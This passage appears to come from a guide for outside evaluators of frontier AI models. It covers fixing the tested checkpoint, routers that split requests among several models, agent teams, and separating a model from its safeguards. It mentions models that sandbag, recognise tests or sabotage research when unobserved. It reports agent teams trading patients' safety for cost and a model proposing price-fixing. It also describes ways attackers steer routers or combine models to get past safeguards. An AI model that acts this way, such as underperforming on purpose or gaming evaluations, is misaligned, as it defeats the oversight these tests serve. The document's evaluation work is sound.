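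The calculation also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. METR's sandbagging monitor missed 21% of artificial examples. If reviewers miss failures at the same rate, the bound becomes 3 divided by 0.79n, and a week of clean runs supports a bound of 0.09% instead of 0.07%.

Such adjustments don't work for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The UK institute raised this problem in its summary on Opus 4.6, along with the possibility that a model sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. More runs of the same kind would not reveal that behaviour. The summary leaves out the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a bound. Evaluators should publish the number of runs and distinct scenarios alongside any clean result.

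Finally, a bound applies only to the version that the evaluator tested.

### Early access or the final checkpoint

Findings that arrive just before release may come too late. METR noted in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 that if it had found significant risks, the best time to deal with them would already have passed. Staff may also be using the model long before outsiders finish testing it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said that outsiders finished their safety tests after the model was already in broad use inside the company, while xAI said that its outside tests came first.

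Testing early creates the opposite problem, because the developer is still training the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during the 20 business days before release. METR, for example, had only earlier checkpoints of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

A later checkpoint can be worse than an earlier one at some tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that some checkpoints did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests and others on hacking or autonomy. The company saw the same pattern in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It therefore counts the highest score by any checkpoint, which is a sensible precaution for dangerous abilities because if one checkpoint can do something, a little more training or better prompting may bring out the same ability in another.

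A highest score is less useful for assessing behaviour, which can change late in training. Sonnet 4.5's tendency to recognise tests emerged during the later stages, so an evaluator with an earlier checkpoint could have seen more natural behaviour than the released model would show. The results would have looked more trustworthy but would not have described the model that was released.

Anthropic checked whether the outside findings on Sonnet 4.5 still applied, and found no significant differences between the checkpoints it had shared and the released model on the points the outsiders had studied. This was useful, but it was still the developer's own assurance. For Opus 4.6, the UK institute itself later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model. That is better evidence because the organisation that made the findings also judged whether they still applied, although the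 system card does not explain how.

Words such as "early" and "late" do not adequately identify a version. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 calls the checkpoints that external testers used "late pre-deployment snapshots", while the testers' summaries in the same document refer to "an early snapshot". Both descriptions may be true, depending on the starting point.

Test scores can depend on a model's settings as well as its checkpoint. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests of GPT-5 at a higher verbosity (a setting for how much the model writes) than customers could select, and it notes that verbosity can affect scores. Models also change after release. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest versions of older models, and warned that their scores might differ slightly from those at launch.

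### A procedure for fixing the version

An evaluator can start early and still reach conclusions about the released model if it divides the work between two checkpoints:

1. Before the window opens, the evaluator tests its connection and agent software on a public model from the same developer. It also chooses a short set of tasks that it will run on every version.
2. The developer provides an early checkpoint that already has most of the new model's abilities. The evaluator uses it for trial runs, elicitation and the first capability tests, and runs the short set.
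3. The developer stops changing the model and names the final checkpoint. The record includes a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It also includes the system prompt, the settings for reasoning and sampling, and the versions of the filters.
4. The evaluator repeats the short set on the final checkpoint with the same agent software, token budget and settings.
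5. If the results differ by more than a limit that both sides agreed in advance, the evaluation reopens. The developer then gives the evaluator more time, or the evaluator withdraws the conclusions that no longer hold.
6. The evaluator does any long series of runs for rare failures on the final checkpoint.
7. The report names the checkpoint and settings behind each result.

An outsider who reaches the model through the developer's servers can't check the hash directly, so a named employee should confirm that the servers are running that file. An evaluator who can see output probabilities can also record them for a few fixed prompts and compare them later. Small differences may come from the hardware, but large ones suggest that the model or its settings have changed.

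Both sides have to set the limit in step 5 before they see the results, because afterwards a developer close to its launch date will be inclined to call any difference noise. Suppose the early checkpoint completes 40% of 200 runs. Even if nothing has changed, the final checkpoint will score slightly differently by chance. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. A limit of 10 points, about two standard errors, would reopen the evaluation by mistake about once in 25 times. It would catch a true change of 15 points about 85% of the time, but a true change of 10 points only half the time. With 800 runs on each checkpoint the standard error halves, and the evaluator can use a limit of 5 points. At 200 runs at a time, the smaller repeat takes 8 hours and the larger one 32 hours, so a few days between the freeze and the release are enough.

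The limit should apply to decreases in score as well as increases. A lower score on the final checkpoint may be good news, but it can also mean that the model refuses more often, a tool has broken or the model is deliberately underperforming.

For serious misbehaviour, a single new failure should be enough to reopen the evaluation. But the short set is too small to detect rare failures reliably, since 200 clean runs give an upper bound of only 1.5% on the failure rate. An evaluator who completes 4,200 clean runs on the early checkpoint and 200 on the final one therefore can't claim a bound of 0.07% for the released model. Step 6 comes after the freeze for this reason. If there is no time for it, the evaluator should state the weaker bound.

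The contract also needs a minimum period between the freeze and the release, say five working days, that restarts if the developer changes the checkpoint. According to miclchen's timeline, METR sent its preliminary findings for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 14 November 2025, only two days after OpenAI warned of a possible bug in the final checkpoint.

### Changes after release

A developer can gain testing time by releasing a model in steps. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and continued testing with partners before making it more widely available. The preview can't replace a test before any release, because some customers were already using the model, but it gave the testers time while fewer people could cause or suffer harm. The evaluator should ask whether the wider release uses the same version as the preview.

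Developers also change models that are already in wide use, often without changing the name. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the new version became sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily. An evaluation of the earlier GPT-4o would not have detected this problem.

A 2025 update to GPT-5 shows what the procedure would add. On 3 October, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The company did not publish safety evaluations comparing the new version with the 15 August version until 27 October, more than three weeks after customers began using the update.

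The update improved one kind of behaviour, but retraining for one purpose can affect others. Under the procedure, OpenAI would have given an evaluator both versions a few days before 3 October. The evaluator would have run the short set on each and reopened the evaluation if the difference exceeded the limit. METR would not have needed to repeat its August tests, which were of GPT-5's separate reasoning model, as long as OpenAI confirmed that it had not changed that model too. If the report had named the model only as "GPT-5", it would have been unclear which model METR had tested.

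In August 2026 OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna but kept the July versions in two of its products, Codex and Work, so two versions of Sol were in use at once. OpenAI labelled the versions by month, which is better than giving them the same name. It treated the August models as having high capability in hacking and in biology and chemistry, and gave them the same safeguards as before.

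METR's report on Sol dates from June, before either label existed. Anyone who wants to rely on it would first have to ask OpenAI whether the July version is the checkpoint METR tested. If so, an evaluator could run the short set on the July and August versions side by side, which is easy while both are available. The settings would have to match. OpenAI ran its own safety tests of the August models at their lowest reasoning setting, which covers most use, so a score from the highest setting would not be comparable.

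For planned updates, the contract could require the developer to notify the evaluator five working days ahead and provide the old and new versions together. As with new releases, the evaluator should compare each version with the last one it fully tested. For urgent fixes, the developer could make the change at once and tell the evaluator within a day, since it should not leave a harmful version online while waiting for a test. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it also adjusted the system prompt of the version that remained in use. OpenAI considers such adjustments less powerful than retraining, so the short set would probably be enough to check them.

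## Testing the separate models behind one product

Naming the version under test is harder when a product's name covers several models. The best-documented example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The name covered five models, an extra setting for one of them and a router. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) observes that this presentation makes it unclear what counts as the model. Outside evaluators examined some of these parts far more closely than others.

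### The parts of GPT-5 and their testers

In ChatGPT, a fast model called gpt-5-main answered most questions, and a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking handled the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on live data, including when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. Once a user reached the usage limit, a "mini" version of each model took over.

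The table shows the tests that OpenAI reported in the system card.

| Part | Role | OpenAI's own tests | Named outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Fast answers | Harmful content, jailbreaks, flattery, factual errors | None |
| gpt-5-thinking | Harder questions | The same, plus deception and dangerous capabilities | METR, Apollo, SecureBio, Pattern Labs, FAR.AI, Gray Swan, Microsoft, CAISI, UK institute |
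| gpt-5-thinking-pro | The reasoning model with extra parallel computing | Biology; other results carried over | None |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Fallback after the limit | Harmful content, jailbreaks, images | None |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Fallback after the limit | The same, plus biology refusals and hacking | None |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | For software developers only | Harmful content, jailbreaks, images | None |
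| Router | Chooses the model | None reported | None |
| ChatGPT as a whole | The product | Some testing inside the product | Two unnamed groups, on hidden instructions in web pages and emails |

The system card explains how OpenAI trained the router but reports no test of its decisions. OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them.

Outside testers examined gpt-5-thinking extensively. Microsoft's team alone ran almost a million adversarial conversations. But the GPT-5 system card names no outside tester for gpt-5-main, the model that answered most questions. Some red teamers worked inside ChatGPT, where the router could have sent their messages to gpt-5-main, but the card does not break down their results by model.

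METR tested only gpt-5-thinking but titled its report as an evaluation of "GPT-5". Sato, of METR, confirmed this in reply to a reader and agreed that the report should have said so. In its next report on an OpenAI model, METR wrote "GPT-5-Thinking".

Concentrating on the reasoning model made some sense, because evaluators looking for dangerous abilities usually start with the most capable model. But the most capable model overall may not be the most capable at every dangerous task. In OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the five scenarios without help, while gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of them in two of 30 attempts. When OpenAI supplied a rough plan, the mini model became the first to break into a simulated online shop. OpenAI thought the mini model probably did better because gpt-5-thinking usually worked for a shorter time. It judged that neither model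 posed a high risk, but an evaluator who tested only gpt-5-thinking would have missed the mini model's better results.

The models also differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks. These failure rates come from OpenAI's tests of known jailbreaks:

| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% |
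| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% |

OpenAI treated its safety results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies" for the pro setting and did not repeat most of the tests. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) criticised a similar decision about GPT-5.4 Pro, which was probably the best model available for some biological research and hacking tasks but had no system card of its own. OpenAI's reasoning is stronger for refusals than for capabilities, because the underlying model is the same but the extra computing is meant to make it perform better. OpenAI partly acknowledged this with GPT-5 by running its biology tests on the pro setting as well.

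### API customers and ChatGPT users

Developers who used GPT-5 through OpenAI's API chose a model directly. ChatGPT users got whichever model the router picked, unless they paid for a plan that let them select one. SecureBio and FAR.AI tested gpt-5-thinking through the API. Their findings apply fairly directly to API customers who used the same model, but have little bearing on ChatGPT users whose questions went to gpt-5-main.

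OpenAI also changed the routing several times in the months after release:

- In August 2025, after complaints about GPT-5, OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing, according to Fortune (2025).
- On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model whichever model the user had selected.
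- By late September, OpenAI was testing a safety router that could switch models for a single message. Willison (2025) quotes this from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.
- On 3 October, as part of its update on distress, OpenAI began sending many of these conversations to the fast model instead, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.
- On 11 December, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions from free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan to a reasoning model, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports.

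An evaluator who tested in late September how ChatGPT answered people in distress might therefore have tested a different model from the one that answered them two weeks later. The December change could also have altered results for free users.

### How products are packaged in late 2026

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one. A year later it had done so for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). One model gave both quick and carefully reasoned answers, and a slider controlled its reasoning time.

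But a single product name still covers several models. The table shows which model answered in ChatGPT's ordinary chat in early December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

| User's plan or selection | Model that answers |
|---|---|
| Free or Go plan, with or without the "Think" button | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| "GPT-6", from Instant to Extra High | GPT-6 Sol |
| "Latest", where the newest update has arrived | GPT-6.2 |
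| "GPT-6 Pro" | GPT-6 Astra |
| "GPT-6 Pro" on the $200 plan, after the weekly limit | GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium |

The last row matters most to an evaluator because the fallback is from an older generation, so a thorough test of GPT-6 Astra would not cover it. The safeguards may also differ between models. For the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI adapted them to each model's capabilities.

ChatGPT still makes some choices automatically. In business accounts, it can add reasoning even when the user has selected Instant, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. OpenAI noted in October that the default presets in ChatGPT Work, a separate product for longer tasks, may use GPT-6.1 Terra for some subscribers and GPT-6.1 Sol for others. Two evaluators with similar subscriptions could therefore test different models without noticing.

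Some products combine models from competing developers. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a router that chooses among OpenAI and Anthropic models based on a request's complexity and which models are available. The same question might go to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the morning and GPT-5.4 in the afternoon. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models would not show how GitHub's router divides risky requests among those models.

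### Why component results do not simply add up

When a router sends each request to one model, the chance that the product fails on a particular request x is

f(x) = r₁(x) × f₁(x) + r₂(x) × f₂(x) + …

Here r₁(x) is the chance that the router sends the request to the first model, and f₁(x) is the chance that the first model then fails. The sum has one term for each model.

The formula is simple, but evaluators can easily go wrong by putting averages into it. Suppose the imaginary chat service's small model gives harmful help on 4% of risky requests and its large model on 1%. The router sends 80% of all traffic to the small model. Multiplying these averages gives

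0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%

But the 80% describes all traffic, and most traffic is harmless. If the router sends 95% of the risky requests to the small model, the product fails more often:

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 1% = 3.85%

If the router instead sends 95% of risky requests to the large model, the rate falls to 1.15%, even though the two models are the same in all three cases.

Knowing what share of risky requests goes to each model may still not be enough to calculate the product's failure rate on them. Suppose half of these requests are plain and half are disguised, for example as fiction. The small model fails on 1% of the plain requests and 7% of the disguised ones, which averages 4%, and the large model fails on 1% of both. If the small model receives 80% of all risky requests, applying the formula to them as a group gives a failure rate of 3.4%. But the actual rate is 4% if the small model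 receives 60% of the plain requests and all the disguised ones, and 2.8% if it receives all the plain requests and 60% of the disguised ones. The evaluator should therefore apply the formula separately to each type of request and then average the results.

OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5 allow a wide range of failure rates for the combined product. On jailbreaks about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main failed 6.6% of the time and the other main model 0.5%. The combined rate would be 5.4% if the router sent 80% of these requests to gpt-5-main and 1.7% if it sent 20%. The system card does not give the actual share.

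Routers designed to save money may well send risky requests to the weaker model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small model that is easy to jailbreak. The routers sent most prompts from a standard set of harmful requests to Mistral-7B, perhaps because such prompts are often short and look easy. They divided requests containing personal data more evenly. Both models are old, so the exact shares are of little use, but a router that chooses only by difficulty and cost can still send harmful requests to the weaker model. A router can also do the opposite and work as a safeguard, as OpenAI's safety router does.

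Someone deliberately seeking harmful help can influence which model answers by rephrasing a request, asking the system to think hard, using up their allowance or buying a plan that lets them choose the model. The highest failure rate among the models they can reach, here 4%, is therefore a better guide to the risk than any average. An evaluator should also consider how much damage an answer could do, since a harmful answer from a small model may contain less useful information.

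If the router chooses a model again for every message, one model may continue an answer that another started. Suppose each message has an 80% chance of going to the small model, independently of the others. Only about 11% of ten-message conversations would then stay with the small model throughout (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), and nearly all the rest would involve both models. Real routers probably switch less often, because a conversation tends to stay on one topic. But an evaluator who holds every test conversation with a single model will not see what happens when the models alternate.

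### How many tests each model receives

Testing the complete product avoids these calculations, but it can leave some models almost untested. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 risky requests to the chat service and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the product's failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the large model answered only 100 of those requests, according to the routing logs, the evaluator can conclude only that its failure rate is below 3% with the same confidence.

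This makes no difference while the routing stays the same. But if the developer later routes all risky requests to the large model, the evaluator can support only the 3% bound.

The problem is worse for models that rarely answer. If a fallback model answered ten of the 1,000 requests without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%. If the test account never reached the usage limit that triggers the fallback, the test provides no evidence about that model.

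Testing each model directly takes far fewer requests. An evaluator would have to send about 10,000 requests to the product to collect 1,000 answers from a model that receives a tenth of them. Sending 1,000 requests directly to each of two models takes 2,000 in total and supports a bound of 0.3% for both.

### When safe parts combine badly

Direct tests of each model can also mislead, because the formula assumes that a single model handles each request. Many AI agents now work in teams, and a team can behave worse than any of its members would alone.

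In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a project manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, who could not message each other. The researchers tested five Anthropic models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, for an average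 of $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between patients and money, and teams gave less weight to patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

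In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An evaluator therefore can't predict how a team will behave by subtracting a standard amount from a single agent's result.

The researchers attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Team members often did not test the assembled program, and when they noticed that it would miss sick patients, they were less likely than single agents to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers used a regression to account for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to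 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The AI model that classified the agents' behaviour was shown how each program had performed before it read the transcripts. The researchers told it to ignore the results and quote evidence, but some bias may remain. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

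Letting the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. An evaluator should ask which agent has that authority and not accept a statement that the agents check one another as evidence that the team is safe.

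The study used only Anthropic's models, every agent in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers chose tasks in which the two goals conflicted. The gap could be much larger or smaller in a commercial product. But the experiment shows that a good result for one agent may not carry over to a team.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in a 2025 paper, cited by Srinivasan and colleagues, that attackers can also combine individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither model does reliably alone. In the imaginary chat service, an attacker might ask the large model only for difficult steps that look harmless, and get the rest from the small one. Each model could pass its own test, because neither would have given a complete harmful answer. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite a paper by Zhu and colleagues, which found that teams of agents exploited previously unknown software flaws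 substantially more often than single agents did.

### The case for testing only the whole product

These results suggest a simpler approach, which is to test the whole product as customers will use it instead of testing its parts. Such a test includes the router's mistakes, the interactions between models and the effect of the safeguards. OpenAI notes in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that some of its tests measure the model without the other layers of protection, and it expects harmful answers to be less common in the actual product. An evaluator who reported only the model's rate of harmful answers would overstate the risk to customers.

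Whole-product tests can also find problems that no part has on its own. For GPT-5, two outside groups spent two weeks attacking the links between ChatGPT and services such as email. They reported 47 findings, including 10 notable issues, and OpenAI changed some of its safeguards before release. Testing the model alone would probably have missed some of these problems. Whole-product tests need little cooperation from the developer, since anyone can buy a subscription once the product is on sale.

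The case for testing the product as a whole is strongest for common harms to ordinary users, such as bad medical advice. The evaluator can sample realistic requests and measure how often the product fails, and it may not matter much which model was responsible.

The case for testing the whole product is weaker for rare and severe dangers. A dangerous ability may exist only in a model that answers few of the test requests, and attackers will look for a way to reach it. A whole-product test is also a poor guide to what API customers get, because they choose a model themselves and may not get the same safeguards. Its results can go out of date whenever the developer changes the router, and GPT-5's router was trained continuously. If the test finds a problem, the developer still has to work out which part to fix.

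### A component test plan

An evaluator can combine both approaches in five kinds of test:

1. **Each model directly.** The evaluator sends the same requests to every model that a user can reach, including the mini versions. These tests measure each model's abilities and failure rates by type of request.
2. **Forced routing.** The developer lets the evaluator fix which model answers inside the finished product. The system prompt, tools and safeguards stay in place, so any difference from the direct test comes from the product around the model.
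3. **The router alone.** The evaluator submits requests and records only which model the router chooses. The set should include harmless and risky requests, several languages, reworded versions of the same question and phrases that might steer the router. The developer should keep the router unchanged during the test.
4. **The whole product with routing logs.** The evaluator uses the product normally, including for long conversations, while the logs record which model answered each message and at what reasoning setting.
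5. **The fallback state.** The developer provides an account that behaves as if it had reached its usage limit. The evaluator repeats the tests there, including conversations that cross the limit halfway through.

If a product uses a team of agents, the evaluator should also test the complete team, with the same roles and permissions that customers will get.

The router test usually takes little compute because the models do not need to answer. If the router sends 80% of one type of request to a particular model, about 250 requests of that type are enough to measure that share to within 5 percentage points. If the developer changes the router, the evaluator can repeat this test and recalculate the product's failure rate without testing the models again.

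The evaluator should also compare the direct tests with the whole-product test. Suppose the direct tests, with 1,000 requests per model, give failure rates of 4% and 1%, as in the example, and the router sends 95% of risky requests to the small model. If there is no filter or other safeguard, the formula predicts about 58 failures in 1,500 requests to the whole product. Chance variation in both sets of tests could shift that number by about 23 in either direction. If the evaluator sees 100 failures, the parts are probably interacting or the router is behaving differently in real use. If there are only 10, some other safeguard is probably blocking harmful answers.

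The logs need to include reasoning settings because these can change unnoticed. OpenAI said that in January 2026 it accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked at its "Extended" setting and did not restore it until 4 February. The model's name and the setting's label stayed the same, but a capability test run during those weeks could have given lower scores.

The plan's duration depends mainly on how long each run takes. Suppose the chat service has two main models and two mini versions, and the evaluator makes 8,000 runs in total, 200 at a time. If each run takes a minute, they finish in 40 minutes, and most of the remaining work is reading and grading the answers. If each run is an eight-hour agent task, they take more than 13 days.

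When tasks are long or the testing window is short, the evaluator has to set priorities. To test for dangerous abilities, the evaluator can run a few trial tasks on every model to find which one to test in depth. GPT-5's hacking results are a reason to include the mini versions in these trials. To test safeguards, the evaluator should start with whichever model is easiest to jailbreak among those that have enough knowledge to be dangerous.

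### When the developer refuses logs or direct access

Developers may not agree to the whole plan, but an evaluator can still reach narrower conclusions.

| What the developer refuses | What the evaluator can still conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Routing logs | Each model's failure rate, and the product's rate during the test | Which model caused a failure in the product |
| Direct access and forced routing | The product's rate, and rates for models that the logs show answered often | Failure rates of models that seldom answered |
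| Logs, direct access and forced routing | The product's rate for one type of account, set of requests and period | Anything about a particular model |
| An account in the fallback state | Results for users who are below their limit | Results for everyone else |

If the evaluator can test every model but cannot see the routing, the weakest model's failure rate is an upper limit on the product's failure rate. In the example, the product should fail on no more than 4% of that set of risky requests, however the router divides them. This limit holds only when one model handles each request from start to finish, so it does not apply to agent teams or to conversations that switch between models.

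Evaluators can sometimes control the routing without help. In June 2026, ChatGPT users could turn off automatic switching in the settings, according to OpenAI. Paying subscribers can also select some models by name, but OpenAI's safety router could override their choice. Evaluators can also use the API if the developer confirms that it offers the same version.

Fallback models can be harder to reach. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 mini in March 2026, paying ChatGPT users could not select it and got it only after reaching their limit on the larger model. An evaluator could reach that limit on purpose, or open a free account, where the "Thinking" option used the same mini model. Opening a free account is quicker, but the account might differ from a paid one in other ways.

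Turley said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. An evaluator without logs can ask after each answer, but should first check the replies against cases where the model is known, because a language model can misidentify itself. Response times and writing style also give hints, but neither is reliable enough to estimate a particular model's failure rate.

An evaluator with neither logs nor direct access should state those limits in the finding. It could defensibly write, "The product gave no harmful answers to 1,000 risky requests sent from a Plus account between 3 and 7 August." Shortening that to "GPT-5 is safe" would extend the claim to models that may not have answered any of the requests.

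## Separating the model from its safeguards and agent software

A product's name may not identify exactly what an evaluator should test, even when the product contains only one model. The developer can sell that model with strict safeguards to the public and with fewer safeguards to selected customers, and customers can run it in different agent software. A test result therefore applies to a configuration, meaning a particular checkpoint with particular safeguards and agent software.

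### One model sold as two products

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's system card. Fable 5 adds filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on building frontier AI models.

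When one of these filters triggers in Anthropic's apps, the app switches to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. This switch is a safeguard, unlike routing between models for cost or speed. API customers get a refusal by default but can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer. The same request to "Fable 5" can therefore produce an answer from either of two models, or no answer.

How often the switch happens depends on what people ask. At launch, Anthropic put the average at less than 5% of sessions. In about 440 automated investigations meant to provoke misuse, Fable 5 fell back to Opus in more than half of the conversations. On ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can write attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Most users of Fable 5 therefore get the stronger model nearly all the time, but someone who wants help with hacking will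 usually get Opus 4.8 or a refusal.

When tested on writing attacks for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic published no hacking scores for Fable 5, saying it performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. This is plausible, but on ExploitBench the safeguards took an average of 27 turns to trigger, so the stronger model had already done some of the work. An outsider could check the claim by running the benchmarks on Fable 5 as sold.

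"Safeguards off" can also mean several things. Mythos 5 has safeguards lifted only in some areas, and it still declines most requests that are clearly harmful. For its expert tests in biology, Anthropic generally used a third version, a helpful-only checkpoint from earlier in training. The company expected this version to be about as capable as the final Mythos 5 but did not compare the two directly. Even the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on harmful biology tasks. An evaluator who reports a result with safeguards off should therefore say which ones were off.

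The system prompt is another part of the configuration. Without one, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both responded harmlessly to about 97% of single harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's app raised Fable 5's rate to 98.5%, cutting its failures by about half. API customers get this benefit only if they write similar instructions themselves.

Anthropic kept the two-product arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 but adjusted its safety measures, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Results from June might not hold for either product.

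### Which configuration outsiders tested

Anthropic's system card identifies the version that most outside testers received.

| Tester | Version tested | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 | Automation of AI research |
| UK institute | Early checkpoints of Mythos 5 | Hacking and autonomy |
| UK institute | Pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5 | Sabotage of safety research |
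| UK institute | Launch version of Fable 5's hacking safeguards | Resistance to attack |
| Gray Swan, private contest | Fable 5 | Resistance to attack |
| Gray Swan, public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Resistance to attack |
| Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Resistance to attack |
| Andon Labs | Fable 5 | Behaviour in a simulated business |

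By 5 June the public contest had drawn about 100,000 attempts, compared with 2,000 in the private one, so most attacks on the safeguards were made against a stand-in. No contestant found a universal jailbreak in either contest. The public contest is reasonable evidence about the general design of the safeguards, and many more people could take part because Anthropic did not have to give them access to Fable 5.

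However, the stand-in's safeguards differed from those on the real product. The first filter is a probe that reads the model's activations, so Anthropic had to train a separate one for Opus 4.8. An evaluator cannot move such a filter from one model to another for testing. If a developer offers a stand-in, the evaluator should ask to repeat at least the most successful attacks on the real product.

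The UK institute tested the real safeguards but had not finished when Anthropic released Fable 5. Within a few days, the institute had obtained some harmful help, though it could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks. It warned that it had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods, so the time it took was not a fair measure of the safeguards' strength.

Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run simulated businesses, used Fable 5 under its public name. None of its tests triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, so the findings describe the model that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share. In the tests, the model proposed fixing prices with competitors. The filters would probably not have prevented this, because they target other kinds of harm. An evaluator who tests a protected product should record whether any safeguard triggered, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a good result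 came from the model or from a filter.

### Four configurations for one set of tasks

An evaluator can separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the agent software by running the same tasks in four configurations. Two of these have the safeguards turned off, which requires the access that the evaluator negotiated before the test.

| | Developer's agent software | Evaluator's agent software |
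|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | What the product does for ordinary customers | What an attacker could get from the protected model with custom software |
| Safeguards off | What trusted partners could do, or anyone if the safeguards failed | What the model can do with software built to get the most out of it |

The higher of the two results with safeguards off is the best estimate of the model's maximum capability. Comparing the rows shows the effect of the safeguards, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the agent software.

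Suppose the imaginary chat service's large model makes 200 attempts at a set of hacking tasks in each configuration, with these success rates:

| | Developer's agent software | Evaluator's agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | 2% | 10% |
| Safeguards off | 40% | 60% |

With the developer's software, the safeguards prevent 95% of the successes. With the evaluator's software, they prevent 83%.

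An evaluator in a hurry might test only the finished product and the unprotected model in the evaluator's own software. These two tests differ in agent software as well as safeguards, so comparing them would overstate the safeguards' effect. The success rates would be 2% and 60%, and the safeguards would appear to prevent 97% of the successes. An attacker who built software as good as the evaluator's would succeed against the safeguarded model 10% of the time, five times as often as the product test suggests.

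The evaluator should run the safeguards-off tests first, because a model will fail a task that is too hard for it even if the safeguards don't work. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Fable 5 by choosing safeguard tests that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had stopped the model. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of these tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards.

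The design also shows which tests to repeat after a change. If the developer changes only a filter, the evaluator can repeat the two tests with safeguards on. If the developer updates its agent software, the evaluator repeats the two tests that use it. If the developer changes the model's weights, the evaluator repeats all four tests.

An evaluator who has time to test only two configurations should usually choose the two that use the evaluator's own software. These tests measure what the model can do and how much of that an attacker could reach, and their results can be compared fairly. They provide little information about ordinary customers, most of whom are not trying to get around the safeguards.

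### A hacking test with safeguards off

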